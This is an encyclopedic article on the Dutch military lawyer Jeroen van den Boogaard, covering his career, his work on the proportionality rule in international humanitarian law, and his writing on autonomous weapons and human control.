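# Jeroen van den Boogaard: military lawyer, scholar of proportionality and Dutch government legal adviser

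## Who is Jeroen van den Boogaard, and what posts has he held?

Jeroen van den Boogaard is a Dutch lawyer who specialises in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. He has served as a military lawyer in the Dutch army, headed the IHL department of the Netherlands Red Cross and taught officers at the Netherlands Defence Academy. Since at least 2020, he has been legal counsel at the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs. His main subject is the proportionality rule, which forbids attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians in relation to the expected military advantage. He defended a doctoral thesis on the rule in 2019 and turned it into a book, *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* (2023).

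The same rule is one of the hard points in the dispute over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Before an attack, a commander must compare civilian harm with military gain, using incomplete information and no common unit. Whether software could make that comparison depends partly on what it requires of a person, and van den Boogaard has written about both questions. He has also joined the Dutch delegation to the expert group in Geneva where governments discuss these weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus in 2026.

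### Career

Van den Boogaard earned a master's degree in law (LL.M.) from Erasmus University Rotterdam, according to the author's note to van den Boogaard (2023). He then held several positions as a military lawyer in the Royal Netherlands Army. The only firm dates from those years come from his blog post *Reimagining IHL Principles Part I* (2020), which mentions that he helped draft the army's IHL manual as a captain from 2000 to 2003.

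Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to make legal advisers available to military commanders. These advisers help commanders decide how to train the troops. They also tell commanders whether a planned target is lawful and what the law requires before and during the attack, but the commander makes the decision.

*PhD Defense Jeroen van den Boogaard* (Amsterdam Center for International Law, 2019) lists two undated posts after his army ones: head of the IHL department at the Netherlands Red Cross, and senior legal adviser at the Ministry of Defence. National Red Cross societies spread knowledge of IHL and help their governments to do the same, so the Red Cross job put him outside the chain of command for a time.

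By 2016 he was assistant professor of military law at the Netherlands Defence Academy, which educates the country's officers, and also lectured in IHL at the University of Amsterdam. An older University of Amsterdam profile adds guest teaching at Leiden University, The Hague University of Applied Sciences and most of the Dutch military training centres. Teaching cadets differs from teaching law students because the teacher has to choose a handful of principles that officers can remember under pressure. In *Reimagining IHL Principles Part II* (2020), he pointed out that any soldier can now carry the full text of the Geneva Conventions on a phone, but nobody consults it in the middle of a firefight.

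He defended his thesis at the University of Amsterdam on 2 October 2019, while still an assistant professor at the Defence Academy. By 8 December 2020 he was Legal Counsel in International Law at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. No source gives the month he moved. In *Warning! Obstacles Ahead!* (2024), he wrote in March 2024 that he had joined the Geneva delegation four years earlier, which would fit a start at the ministry in early 2020. But in September 2020 the blog International Law Reporter (2020) still listed him at the Defence Academy when it announced a book he had co-edited. Neither is conclusive, because a delegation can include people from outside the foreign ministry, and books often carry the affiliation an editor had when the text went to press.

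The ministry's Legal Affairs Department gives legal support in nearly every area of law, represents the Netherlands before European and international courts, and coordinates the approval and ratification of treaties, according to the Government of the Netherlands' page *Secretary-General (SG) and Deputy Secretary-General (PSG)*. One legal officer in its International Law Division, for example, works on cyber operations, IHL, international criminal law and accountability, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *Janine Ensing* (2023). A legal counsel in such a department advises the government on what the law permits and helps frame its positions abroad, while an army lawyer deals mostly with what a particular unit may do.

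The most recent dated record of his positions is the author's note to the March 2024 article, which lists him as legal counsel at the ministry and lecturer at the University of Amsterdam. Whether he still holds either position in December 2026 is unconfirmed. According to the same note, he writes in his personal capacity, and his earlier posts from the ministry years carry a similar disclaimer. His published opinions are therefore his own, even where they match Dutch policy.

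### Professional bodies and expert groups

His University of Amsterdam profile, which predates his doctorate, lists him as a co-convenor of The Hague Initiative for Law and Armed Conflict, a board member of the Militair Rechtelijke Vereniging (the Dutch military law association) and a member of the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War. His doctoral research was part of a forum that links the Defence Academy, the University of Amsterdam's law faculty and the T.M.C. Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague.

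Rogier Bartels, who was co-convening The Hague Initiative by 2012, had also been a legal adviser at the Netherlands Red Cross and a researcher at the Defence Academy, according to Armed Groups and International Law (2012). Bartels later edited a book with van den Boogaard.

Three international expert groups mattered more for his research because they dealt with the conduct of hostilities while he was writing his thesis. One was a study group of the International Law Association, a worldwide society of international lawyers, which reported in 2017 on the challenges of modern warfare. The Amsterdam Center for International Law lists him as a co-author of a work headed by Terry Gill, Robin Geiß and Robert Heinsch, which is very likely that report. In 2016 he also took part in an expert meeting on proportionality held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Laval University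 in Quebec.

Chatham House, the London policy institute, ran the last of the three, a project on how to assess the civilian harm that an attack may cause. It held a roundtable in March 2018 and published its report later that year. Van den Boogaard mentions his part in the project in a footnote to his thesis, *Proportionality in international humanitarian law* (2019), where he also disagrees with the outcome. He treats the probability of success as a separate factor, whereas the Chatham House report includes the likelihood of harm or gain in the weight given to each.

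### Publications

Much of what he has published concerns proportionality or, since 2015, autonomous weapons. The rest shows how far his practice ranges.

Van den Boogaard edited *Military Operations and the Notion of Control Under International Law* with Bartels, Paul Ducheine, Eric Pouw and Joop Voetelink. The 459-page volume honours Terry Gill, a professor of the law of military operations. Its contributors examine control over detainees, migrants at sea, the armed forces themselves and the amount of force that troops may use. The publisher's description also mentions control in the context of autonomous weapons. Some records date the book to 2020 and others to 2021.

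His two December 2020 posts on the principles of IHL appeared on Articles of War, the blog of the Lieber Institute at the United States Military Academy. They are partly a criticism of his own early work. The army manual he had helped to draft lists five principles: military necessity, humanity, distinction, proportionality, and honour and good faith. The Defence Academy built its basic course for cadets around them. Van den Boogaard came to think that the list serves soldiers badly, chiefly because most of it gives no specific guidance on people and objects that have fallen into enemy hands. He also argued that necessity, humanity and chivalry explain why the rules exist but are not themselves binding.

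In their place he proposed distinction, precautions, the ban on weapons and methods that cause unnecessary suffering, protection, and humane treatment. He demoted proportionality to a specific rule. He offered the list to start a discussion, without a full argument for each item.

Two further blog posts apply treaty law to the war in Ukraine. The first, in the Articles of War *Ukraine Symposium* (2022), followed a prisoner exchange on 29 June 2022 in which 144 Ukrainian soldiers reportedly returned home, including 95 who had defended the Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol. States usually negotiate such exchanges, but van den Boogaard asked what they owe prisoners whether or not they reach a deal.

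His answer starts from the purpose of captivity, which is to keep soldiers out of the fighting, not to punish them. Able-bodied prisoners may go free early if they promise not to fight again and the law of both states allows it, or if the two sides agree to release them after a long captivity. A state may choose to send wounded prisoners to a neutral country for treatment, but it must repatriate prisoners whose wounds or illness are incurable, those unlikely to recover within a year, and those who have recovered but whose mental or physical fitness seems gravely diminished. He did not claim that this duty lay behind the June exchange, since nobody outside the negotiations knew. Given the scale of the war, he thought both sides probably held more prisoners who qualified.

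He wrote the second with Dario Pronesti, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, for the Articles of War *Ukraine Symposium* (2023). It deals with landmines. In March 2023, Russia and Ukraine had both accepted the mine rules attached to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states also hold the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Only Ukraine had joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They concluded that any Ukrainian use of such mines was therefore unlawful, while Russia could use them lawfully if it met the requirements on design, monitoring and clearance.

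The two lawyers applied the treaty text just as closely to a French anti-vehicle mine that may explode when a mine detector's signal reaches it. Pro-Russian sources had called Ukraine's use of this mine illegal. The treaty forbids only mines "specifically designed" to react to common detectors, so van den Boogaard and Pronesti found the weapon lawful if Ukraine took all due precautions. They conceded that the overall legal position may look unsatisfactory on humanitarian grounds, and noted that dense minefields had stopped a Russian advance on Vuhledar.

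### The legal terms

The first duty of anyone who plans an attack is distinction: they must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and aim only at the former. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An attack aimed at protected civilians is unlawful however much the attacker would gain from it.

An attack on a lawful target can still kill or injure civilians nearby, or damage their property. Lawyers call this harm collateral damage, and the proportionality rule limits it. States first wrote the rule into a treaty in 1977, in articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I. It forbids an attack that may be expected to cause "incidental loss of civilian life, injury to civilians ...", or a mixture of these, that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

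Both parts of that test concern what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the outcome alone does not make a strike unlawful or excuse a reckless one. As van den Boogaard stressed in the first of his Articles of War posts on principles, the rule applies only to attacks expected to cause collateral damage.

Precautions in attack are the practical steps around this judgement. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least limit civilian harm. They must give civilians effective warning where circumstances permit. If it becomes clear that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

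Different people make these decisions at different levels of command. The tactical level covers single engagements, such as a platoon under fire from a farmhouse. At the operational level, staffs plan larger operations, such as cutting an enemy's supply routes into a city. The strategic level covers the whole campaign. The level affects how much advantage an attack seems to offer. The same bridge can look like a minor gain to the platoon beside it but a major one to the staff that planned the operation.

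In a 2016 blog post, Van den Boogaard described an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. He added that armed forces already own many weapons with some degree of autonomy. Governments had still not agreed on a definition when he returned to the subject in 2024.

They had not agreed on meaningful human control either. The phrase, used in the debate since 2013, refers to the human involvement that the use of such weapons should require. For some it means that a person approves each strike. It can also mean that people choose the place, time and kind of target before switching the weapon on and leaving it to run.

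## How does he think the proportionality rule should be applied?

Roughly the first half of Van den Boogaard's doctoral thesis is about what kind of legal norm proportionality is, and the rest is about how a commander should apply it. In the abstract, published by the Amsterdam Center for International Law, he concludes that the rule is an imprecise and flexible yardstick that still helps to protect civilians. He thinks that in close cases commanders should favour civilians more than the wording of the rule suggests.

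Van den Boogaard's Cambridge University Press book, at 310 pages, is shorter than his thesis. Its last chapter, *Determining Excessiveness and a Plea for Tilting the Balance towards Humanity* (2023), repeats the plea under the title he gave it four years earlier. The grading scale, the worked example and the draft of a stricter rule all date from the thesis.

### A principle as well as a rule

A legal rule forbids or requires something in a defined situation, while a principle applies more broadly. Van den Boogaard found that proportionality functions as both. It limits what a state may do in self-defence and how much force police and soldiers may use under human rights law. Within IHL, it limits not only collateral damage but also the destruction of enemy property and the choice of weapons against enemy soldiers. He inferred from this a general principle of proportionality that applies in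 armed conflict. It can help lawyers interpret a vague rule or settle a case that no rule covers, but it cannot override a specific rule.

There is no agreed way to prove that such a principle exists, so van den Boogaard borrowed a test from the Dutch scholar Frits Kalshoven. A norm passes if states support it to some degree (in their military manuals, for example), if it reflects a widely recognised core value of humanity, and if it has broad support in informed international debate. This test is easier to meet than the one for customary law. Van den Boogaard warned that lawyers who find principles too easily will present the law they want as existing law.

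Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, called the idea of a general principle of proportionality "completely untenable". Jann Kleffner argued in 2012 that any limit on force against military targets has to come from an express rule, because war is an exceptional state of affairs in which whatever the law of war does not forbid is allowed. The IHL scholar Nils Melzer has suggested that a wider proportionality requirement could support a duty to capture an enemy instead of killing him. On Kleffner's 2012 view, soldiers would have that duty only if an express rule imposed it.

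In two posts on IHL principles for the blog Articles of War in December 2020, Van den Boogaard leaned towards the opposite view from the one in his thesis. In the first, he adapted a scheme from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin that places principles between the foundations of the law and its specific rules. Rules are specific enough for a court to convict a soldier who breaks one. He classed proportionality as a rule, partly because it is so narrow and partly because states codified it so late. In the second post, he placed it under the principle of precautions, so that a soldier turns to the detailed rule only when the principle gives too little guidance.

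In both the posts and the thesis, van den Boogaard treats the ban on excessive collateral damage as a rule. The publisher's description of his book also stresses the rule, and says the book will debunk the "myth" that proportionality works only as a principle. In the thesis, he bases the duty to take precautions on a general principle of proportionality. In the first post, he considered much the same idea but found it more logical to treat proportionality as one part of a broader precautionary norm. This difference matters beyond specialists because two of his six reasons for favouring civilians depend on the general principle.

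### Grading advantage and harm

The literal meaning of "excessive" favours the attacker. If the word means more than is normal or necessary, harm that equals the military advantage is not excessive, and harm slightly above it may not be either. Van den Boogaard accepted that this is the ordinary meaning but argued against relying on it. He also rejected a still looser reading, under which an attack is unlawful only if the harm is "clearly" excessive. That is the threshold for prosecution under international criminal law, and a commander planning an attack has to meet the stricter test.

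His procedure has four steps. The commander assesses the expected harm and the expected advantage, gives each a value, compares the two, and then launches, postpones or cancels the attack. In *‘Excessive’ ambiguity* (2013), an attempt to give military lawyers a clearer standard, Wright had proposed three grades for these values: marginal, moderate and substantial. Van den Boogaard thought three grades too crude for the variety of real combat and proposed five: marginal, minor, medium, major and massive.

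Civilian harm is easier to grade than military advantage. Wright had suggested that armed forces could set numbers in advance, so that two to four expected civilian casualties would count as moderate harm and five or more as substantial. Advanced armed forces already require higher-level approval for attacks they expect to affect more than a certain number of civilians, and van den Boogaard would tie his grades to those thresholds.

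Military advantage depends far more on context. One published scheme awards points for the target's importance to each side and for its distance. Van den Boogaard thought that forces with large planning staffs might develop something similar, though they would presumably keep it secret. It would be useless to a unit with no time for elaborate planning. The grades are only a guide for the commander, who still has to check the answer against common sense.

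He then arranges the grades in a grid, with advantage along the top and harm down the side. A diagonal line divides lawful attacks from unlawful ones, so an attack expected to bring a major advantage and minor harm is lawful. In practice the line is a zone, because reasonable commanders will disagree about attacks near the middle. Any decision within that zone complies with the rule. The book's chapter *Assessing Proportionality* (2023) discusses this reasonable commander standard.

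The line also bends at both ends. At the bottom of the scale, a marginal advantage is unlikely to be "concrete and direct", as Additional Protocol I requires, so he would call off the attack even if the expected harm was also marginal. At the top, the treaty forbids certain attacks outright, such as bombarding a whole town because it contains several separate military targets. He reads these bans as cases in which the states that wrote the treaty had already judged the harm excessive.

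### Probability of success

He adds the probability that the attack will go as planned as a third factor, alongside advantage and harm. This includes both how likely the advantage is to materialise and how likely the harm is to stay within the estimate.

His example is a strike on a senior enemy commander. Killing him would bring a major advantage, and the planners expect medium harm to civilians, so the attack is lawful on the grid. But if the strike has only a very small chance of succeeding, perhaps because nobody is sure where the commander is, the civilians face the same danger for what is probably no advantage. Van den Boogaard concludes that the expected harm is then excessive.

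Van den Boogaard wanted commanders to be "pretty sure" or "very confident" of their predictions. In a Harvard University programme's commentary on the law of air and missile warfare, "expected" and "anticipated" in the rule mean more likely than not. He found a fifty-fifty standard unsatisfactory for civilians and for military effectiveness. Commanders could express their certainty as a percentage, but he thought degrees of confidence more practical because they are making a prediction. A commander who is less sure than that must limit the harm to far less than a reliable attack would justify.

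The Chatham House method, which builds likelihood into the weights of harm and advantage, gives the same answer in the example of the senior commander. A major advantage that will probably not be achieved counts as a minor one, and medium harm outweighs it. The two methods can give different answers when harm and advantage are equally uncertain. Discounting both by half leaves the balance unchanged, but van den Boogaard would still treat the attack as a gamble and require the expected harm to be far lower. His version is more protective in such cases, but it has no threshold for how much lower the harm must be.

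Van den Boogaard discussed the American attempts to kill Saddam Hussein in 2003 as an example. Marc Garlasco, a former head of high-value targeting for the United States, said in a television interview that fifty airstrikes on Saddam and other senior figures had killed a couple of hundred civilians. None of the strikes hit its intended target. Van den Boogaard accepted that Saddam's death would have had great military value, but he judged the chance of hitting him to be very small because the attackers knew their information was unreliable.

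A better documented case from the same war concerns Ali Hasan al-Majid, the Iraqi general known as Chemical Ali. Van den Boogaard recounts from the British Iraq Inquiry that on 4 April 2003 British officers expected al-Majid to visit a group of houses in Basra. They estimated that a strike would cause 39 casualties by day and 51 by night. The Defence Secretary approved the attack, but the British called it off because of reports that al-Majid had left. American aircraft bombed the site the next morning. They missed him, and Human Rights Watch counted 17 dead civilians.

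Van den Boogaard inferred from this case, and from an Israeli strike that killed the Hamas commander Salah Shehadeh in Gaza in 2002, that states presumably accept between 20 and 50 civilian deaths when they attack a high-level commander. The evidence is weak. The British estimate was of casualties, which usually include the wounded, and the inquiry did not establish what the American planners expected. The Israeli case counts against his inference. A commission of inquiry found that the attack had killed thirteen uninvolved civilians as well as Shehadeh's wife and daughter, and had injured dozens more. It called those consequences disproportionate in hindsight, but cleared the decision-makers because faulty intelligence had led them to expect much less harm.

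### Close cases

Van den Boogaard thinks a commander should postpone or cancel an attack when the harm and advantage are equal. A literal reading of the rule would allow the attack, since the harm does not exceed the advantage. He gives six reasons for his view.

Three of his arguments come from the text of Additional Protocol I. The rule appears in the parts of the treaty that protect civilians, so protecting civilians is presumably its main purpose. Military advantage counts only if it is "concrete and direct", but the treaty does not require this of civilian harm. The treaty also obliges armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and he uses this duty as a guide to interpreting any imprecise rule.

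Another reason is fairness. Soldiers make honest mistakes, such as trusting bad intelligence or entering the wrong coordinates. Weapons fail, and weather blows them off course. None of this breaks the proportionality rule if the attacker could not have expected it, so civilians bear the risk of accidents. In return, he argues, they should get the benefit of the doubt.

The remaining two rely on his general principle. One uses the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of international law" where no treaty covers a case. He thinks the clause allows lawyers to use the general principle when they interpret the specific rule. The other treats the principle as a touchstone for any rule of IHL with vague terms, such as "excessive" in the proportionality rule.

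Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, had taken a very different view in 2006. In the passage that van den Boogaard quotes, Schmitt argued that the rule bans only attacks with "no proportionality at all between the ends sought and the expected harm", not every attack in which the expected harm slightly outweighs the military gain. He thought that talk of balancing relied on a fiction, since nobody can measure civilian deaths and military gain precisely. For him, the test was ultimately whether the commander acted reasonably in the circumstances.

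The six reasons are not equally strong against this view. The words "concrete and direct" determine which advantages a commander may count, but not how much harm those advantages can justify. The rule's place in the treaty shows that states wanted to protect civilians, but it doesn't show how far, and Schmitt could reply that they settled this when they chose the word "excessive". The two reasons that rest on the general principle will not persuade anyone who agrees with Dinstein, who also reads the Martens Clause as only a reference to customary law.

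The duty of constant care is harder for Schmitt to dismiss, because it is in the treaty and covers every operation. The ICRC takes the same side in its official commentary, holding that civilians' interests should prevail where there is reason to hesitate. The argument from fairness is the most original of the six, though a footnote in the thesis limits it. Advanced armed forces often plan for the worst case for civilians, and so do not leave them with most of the risk. These forces are also the best able to use his scale.

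The two men's views are closer than they look, since both reject exact measurement and leave the commander some latitude. They disagree about cases where the harm equals the advantage or modestly exceeds it. Van den Boogaard's position on these cases is not quite settled. He writes that the commander "must" call off an attack when the two sides balance, but he also holds that no commander who stays within the zone of reasonable disagreement breaks the rule. The two statements fit together if the first is an instruction for planning an attack and the second a standard for judging it afterwards, though he doesn't spell that out.

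### What counts at each level of command

A commander also needs to know which advantage and harm to compare, which depends on the level of the decision. In van den Boogaard's simplest case, an enemy tank is in a village that the attacking force has no plan to capture. An airstrike on the tank matters only tactically, so the commander compares the advantage of destroying it with the harm from that one strike.

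Staffs who plan a larger operation must consider more than an officer who orders one strike does. They usually have failure rates for their weapons, from tests or earlier use, and must include them in the expected harm, which the officer normally need not do. (Under a stricter rule in a footnote, a weapon's known failures count toward expected civilian harm if they have already harmed civilians.) Planners should also allow for some of their intelligence being wrong. Knock-on effects, such as environmental damage and psychological harm to civilians, also count at this level if reliable reports or past experience make them foreseeable.

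A small attack can have strategic value, as when destroying an air-defence system opens the way for a whole campaign. Van den Boogaard allows the attacker to count this wider advantage only if the attacker also counts the wider harm. NATO's 1999 bombing of the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade killed between ten and seventeen civilians. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal assessed the attack as part of a campaign against the entire Yugoslav command network, and found the casualties high but not clearly disproportionate. Van den Boogaard complained that the committee gave so little of its reasoning that nobody can tell whether it also considered the civilian harm from the rest of that campaign.

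The most concrete example at the strategic level is the set of British estimates made before the invasion of Iraq. Two months before the war, the Ministry of Defence used air operations over Iraq in 1998 and 1999 to estimate that an air campaign would kill around 150 civilians and injure 500. It used experience from the Second World War to estimate that street fighting in Basra would cause another 200 to 2,000 civilian casualties. Van den Boogaard welcomed the effort but doubted that figures from the 1940s still applied. His larger objection was that the inquiry's section on civilian casualties did not weigh the estimates against a military advantage. Without that comparison, he wrote, an estimate of harm is worthless as a test of proportionality.

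The safety of a commander's own troops matters most at the tactical level. In 2010 a German company under Captain Mike Zimmermann came under fire for sixteen hours in the Afghan province of Baghlan. Zimmermann wanted to shell the main enemy position with a heavy mortar so that his men could withdraw, but his observer had seen women and children there and could not confirm that they were taking part in the fighting. Zimmermann held fire, and his soldiers asked whether he would rather have them die. Instead, he had aircraft drop two bombs, the second closer to the enemy position than the first, and used the lull to pull his men out. Van den Boogaard took the case as proof that commanders can give their own soldiers' lives great weight without making that weight absolute.

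### A stricter rule, and why he hesitates to propose it

In the thesis, van den Boogaard also drafted a replacement for the rule as a starting point for discussion. The present text permits collateral damage unless it is excessive, whereas his draft forbids it unless the attacker can justify it. The draft also requires the attacker to take the probability of success into account.

The draft has two tiers. If an attack may kill or injure civilians or damage specially protected objects, the attacker may proceed only if military necessity "imperatively requires" it and the advantage would "clearly justify" the loss. For ordinary civilian property, the test is the same without the words "imperatively" and "clearly". This lower tier also covers medical personnel and soldiers who are out of the fight because they are wounded or have surrendered. They would gain protection, since the current rule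 does not mention them, but it is odd that a draft meant to give human life more weight than property puts wounded soldiers in the same tier as ordinary civilian property.

He would not necessarily support changing the law. If states reopened the text, they might end up with a rule that is less useful to armed forces and less protective of civilians. He also expected governments to refuse, and commanders to dislike a longer and more demanding test. The draft would still be partly subjective, because someone would have to decide what an advantage can "justify".

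He proposed a large survey that would put the same scenarios to military personnel and civilians to find out where, on average, they draw the line between acceptable and excessive harm. He thought artificial intelligence might then vary the scenarios. He did not expect the survey to produce an exchange rate between civilian lives and bridges. But it could show whether commanders would decide differently under his draft than under the present rule. If they did, he thought states might have a reason to reconsider the text.

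## What has he argued about autonomous weapons and human control?

In 2015, four years before he finished his thesis, Van den Boogaard asked whether an autonomous weapon could make the proportionality judgement itself. By 2021 he and a co-author were asking which human decisions could keep such a weapon's effects within the law. Under this later approach, a weapon that cannot judge proportionality may still be lawful if a commander has judged it well enough beforehand.

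### Whether a weapon can apply the rule

His article *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) examined the claim that proportionality is a major obstacle to using autonomous weapons lawfully. He considered which features of the rule weigh against using them and which suggest that civilians might be safer if armed forces did. He concluded that the weapons could not make proportionality assessments on their own at the operational or strategic level. He also did not expect people to disappear entirely from the battlefield in the near future.

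His thesis helps to explain why the level matters, because planning staffs have to consider the purpose of the operation as well as the result of a single strike. A sensor can identify a vehicle as a tank, but the value of destroying it may depend on whether the army plans to take the next town or go around it. An autonomous weapon would need that plan, and every change to it, to assess the advantage of a strike.

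His writing about soldiers under fire implies that uncrewed weapons have a possible benefit for civilians. A group commander whose unit is surrounded may take its survival into account when deciding what to do. An uncrewed weapon has no crew to save, so its commander can let it hold fire and risk losing it. The benefit is smaller if the weapon is protecting troops nearby.

In 2015 van den Boogaard thought the first "truly autonomous" weapons were fast approaching. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, had written on the Völkerrechtsblog that April that armed forces were already using autonomous weapons lawfully. Their views differ largely because van den Boogaard was referring only to "truly" autonomous weapons. Some lawyers count the American Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS as autonomous. These systems defend against incoming shells or missiles, and all three were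 in service by 2019.

In March 2026 the ICRC (2026) described autonomous weapons without mentioning learning or intelligence. Once someone activates the weapon, it strikes when its surroundings match a general target profile. The user cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where. A fairly simple machine can meet that description, so the legal problem does not depend on the advanced software van den Boogaard expected.

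### Places without civilians

In March 2016 the ICRC hosted a meeting at Versoix, near Geneva, where representatives of 20 states and individual experts discussed what human control over autonomous weapons should involve (ICRC, 2016). Van den Boogaard commented on the international law blog Opinio Juris the following week. He wrote that some person always deploys the weapon, but that it was unclear what would follow if the weapon then made the decisions that IHL requires. He doubted, for instance, whether it could verify that its target was lawful. He also reported the fear that a weapon able to learn from earlier operations might start choosing targets unpredictably.

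He saw the fewest difficulties in places without civilians, such as beneath the high seas, where IHL seemed to him "no obstacle" to using autonomous weapons. If an attacker expects no civilian harm, there is nothing to weigh against the military advantage. Where civilians may be present, the attacker's judgements about targets and harm depend on information that may change after the weapon is released.

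Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, two Italian academics, argue in *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019) that a person should have to approve each attack on people or crewed vehicles, even on the high seas or in a desert. They say someone must check whether the people in the target are wounded or have surrendered. The proportionality rule does not cover wounded or surrendered soldiers, but other rules forbid attacking them. Van den Boogaard's example is therefore stronger for proportionality than for international humanitarian law as a whole.

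In the 2016 post, van den Boogaard noted that computers, data storage and communications had improved exponentially, and he saw no reason why self-adapting weapons would not do the same. He thought complex algorithms might reliably identify the military advantage of attacking a particular target. In his thesis three years later, he called military advantage the harder side of the proportionality assessment to grade, because it depends so much on context. Better software can help only if the staff supply that context and keep it up to date.

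### Software that advises commanders

In his thesis, Van den Boogaard proposed a survey asking soldiers and civilians where they draw the line on excessive harm. He also suggested feeding the answers to artificial intelligence software, which would run endless slight variations of the original scenarios. The results might narrow the grey area between acceptable and excessive harm, and planners and commanders could then use the algorithms to help them decide. He thought it unlikely that this would turn proportionality into an objective rule.

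Some scholars expected autonomous weapons to make the whole proportionality assessment with no person involved. Van den Boogaard questioned whether anyone should trust a weapon that is "really only a very sophisticated 'pocket-calculator'" to decide alone whether civilian harm is excessive. The phrase is Frits Kalshoven's, and van den Boogaard had already quoted it on the last page of his own 2015 article.

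The phrase does little to support his argument, since people trust calculators because calculators are better at arithmetic than they are. His account of the rule gives a better reason for doubt. Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, so nobody has a set of correct answers to test the software against. Even a survey showing what most commanders would do in a given case wouldn't establish that they were right.

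The altered scenarios also pose a problem for Van den Boogaard's hope that the survey would produce "a wealth of State practice", the record of what states do that lawyers use to interpret the law. Serving officers' answers might count as weak evidence of state practice, although the cases are hypothetical. The software's answers to new scenarios would only be predictions of what those officers might have said.

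Software that only advises can also end up making the decision, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestions too readily. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn of this automation bias and link it to cases in which the Patriot air-defence system hit friendly forces. They want weapons to present information in a form operators can understand, and to explain any action the weapons suggest. A commander who sees only the words "not excessive" on a screen has little to check. Van den Boogaard wanted a common-sense check on his own five-grade scale. To apply the same check to an algorithm, a commander would need to see at least its estimates of harm and advantage.

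### Control outside the weapon

Van den Boogaard next wrote on the subject with Mark Roorda, for a volume in honour of Terry Gill that Van den Boogaard also co-edited. In *'Autonomous' Weapons and Human Control* (2021), they argued that the debate's focus had been "too narrow and misguided" from the start, with most participants concentrating on the weapon and its autonomy. They argued that the law requires control over the effects of force, and that people can exercise this control through decisions before, during and even after a weapon's use.

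Roorda had set out much of the groundwork alone in a book published by a NATO headquarters. In *NATO's Targeting Process*, Roorda (2015) argued that no rule of IHL requires a weapon to distinguish soldiers from civilians or to calculate proportionality. The law requires only that the attack comply, whether through the weapon's abilities or the way people use it. He therefore called the debate over whether robots will ever be able to make these assessments "both speculative and irrelevant". Van den Boogaard published an article on nearly the same question that year.

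NATO's procedure has six phases. Staff analyse the commander's goals, develop and check targets, compare the available weapons, assign one, plan and carry out the mission, and then assess the result. Until the weapon is on its way, staff can reject it or restrict its use. The assessment comes too late to protect anyone the weapon has already hit, but it affects the decision to attack again.

For Roorda, the most important decision is the last one that can still influence the violence. For a sniper, that is pulling the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogramme in flight, it comes when reprogramming stops being feasible. For a weapon that searches an area for tanks by itself, it is the launch. Whoever makes that decision has to consider the situation, the weapon's likely behaviour, the reliability of the intelligence, the legal and operational requirements, and what might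 change before the weapon strikes. Unless they are convinced that the effects will be lawful, they should postpone or cancel the attack.

Wood (2026) takes a similar position on a related rule in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. Critics say that autonomous weapons violate the principle of distinction because they cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected people. Wood replies that these critics misunderstand the principle, which forbids indiscriminate attacks and making civilians the object of attack.

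The 2021 argument fits van den Boogaard's earlier conclusion about the higher levels of command. If a weapon cannot assess proportionality at those levels, the planning staff must do it before launch, as they already do for other weapons. Single engagements are harder, because the weapon may reach its target hours after anyone last looked at the area.

### Six hours over farmland

Suppose a military staff releases a loitering weapon, which circles until it finds a target, over a few square kilometres of farmland at six in the morning. It can fly for six hours and will attack any vehicle that matches its profile of an enemy tank, and nobody can recall it.

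The staff make most of the judgements before launch. They decide that the tanks are lawful targets and that destroying one would bring a medium advantage on van den Boogaard's scale. Reconnaissance at dawn shows that the villagers have left, so the staff expect marginal harm. They know from tests how often the weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank, and they are confident in the intelligence. The launch is lawful on those facts.

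Some of these judgements, such as the size of the explosion and the test results, should still hold at noon. Others can become outdated even though the tanks still match the profile. At nine o'clock a column of displaced families turns onto the farm road, and a tank stops beside it. An attack there would now cause major harm for the same medium advantage. An hour later the crew of another tank climb out and surrender, so attacking them would be unlawful, and there may be little reason to destroy the tank.

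If nobody could have foreseen the column, the strike at nine does not make the launch unlawful under the proportionality rule. The attacker must also suspend or cancel an attack once it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive, but here no one is watching to notice this, and no one could stop the weapon if they did.

Roorda writes that a commander can reduce the uncertainty by shortening the time between the decision and the strike, shrinking the area, choosing targets that do not resemble civilian objects, gathering more intelligence or setting up a perimeter. A twenty-minute flight over the same fields would rely on much more recent information. Roorda also sees a paradox in sophisticated weapons. The more complex the system, the less a commander may understand how it would respond, and the more tightly he may restrict it.

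### The objection about civilians

Amoroso and Tamburrini criticised what they called the Dutch or "wider loop" approach, in which commanders exercise human control while planning an attack. They attributed it to the Dutch government and cited Roorda's 2015 chapter and *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the advisory committee on international law. Their criticism applies to any version of the argument that relies on planning, though they did not aim it at van den Boogaard, whose chapter with Roorda appeared two years after those texts.

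They accepted that the approach may have limited relevance to deliberate targeting, in which the attacker knows where the targets are, but they still wanted a person to approve the attack. They found it largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting, in which the attacker pursues targets that turn up later. If civilians are in the area, the state still owes them a duty of care but has given up the means to influence what happens. They worried most about loitering weapons, because the conditions that justified the launch may change quickly.

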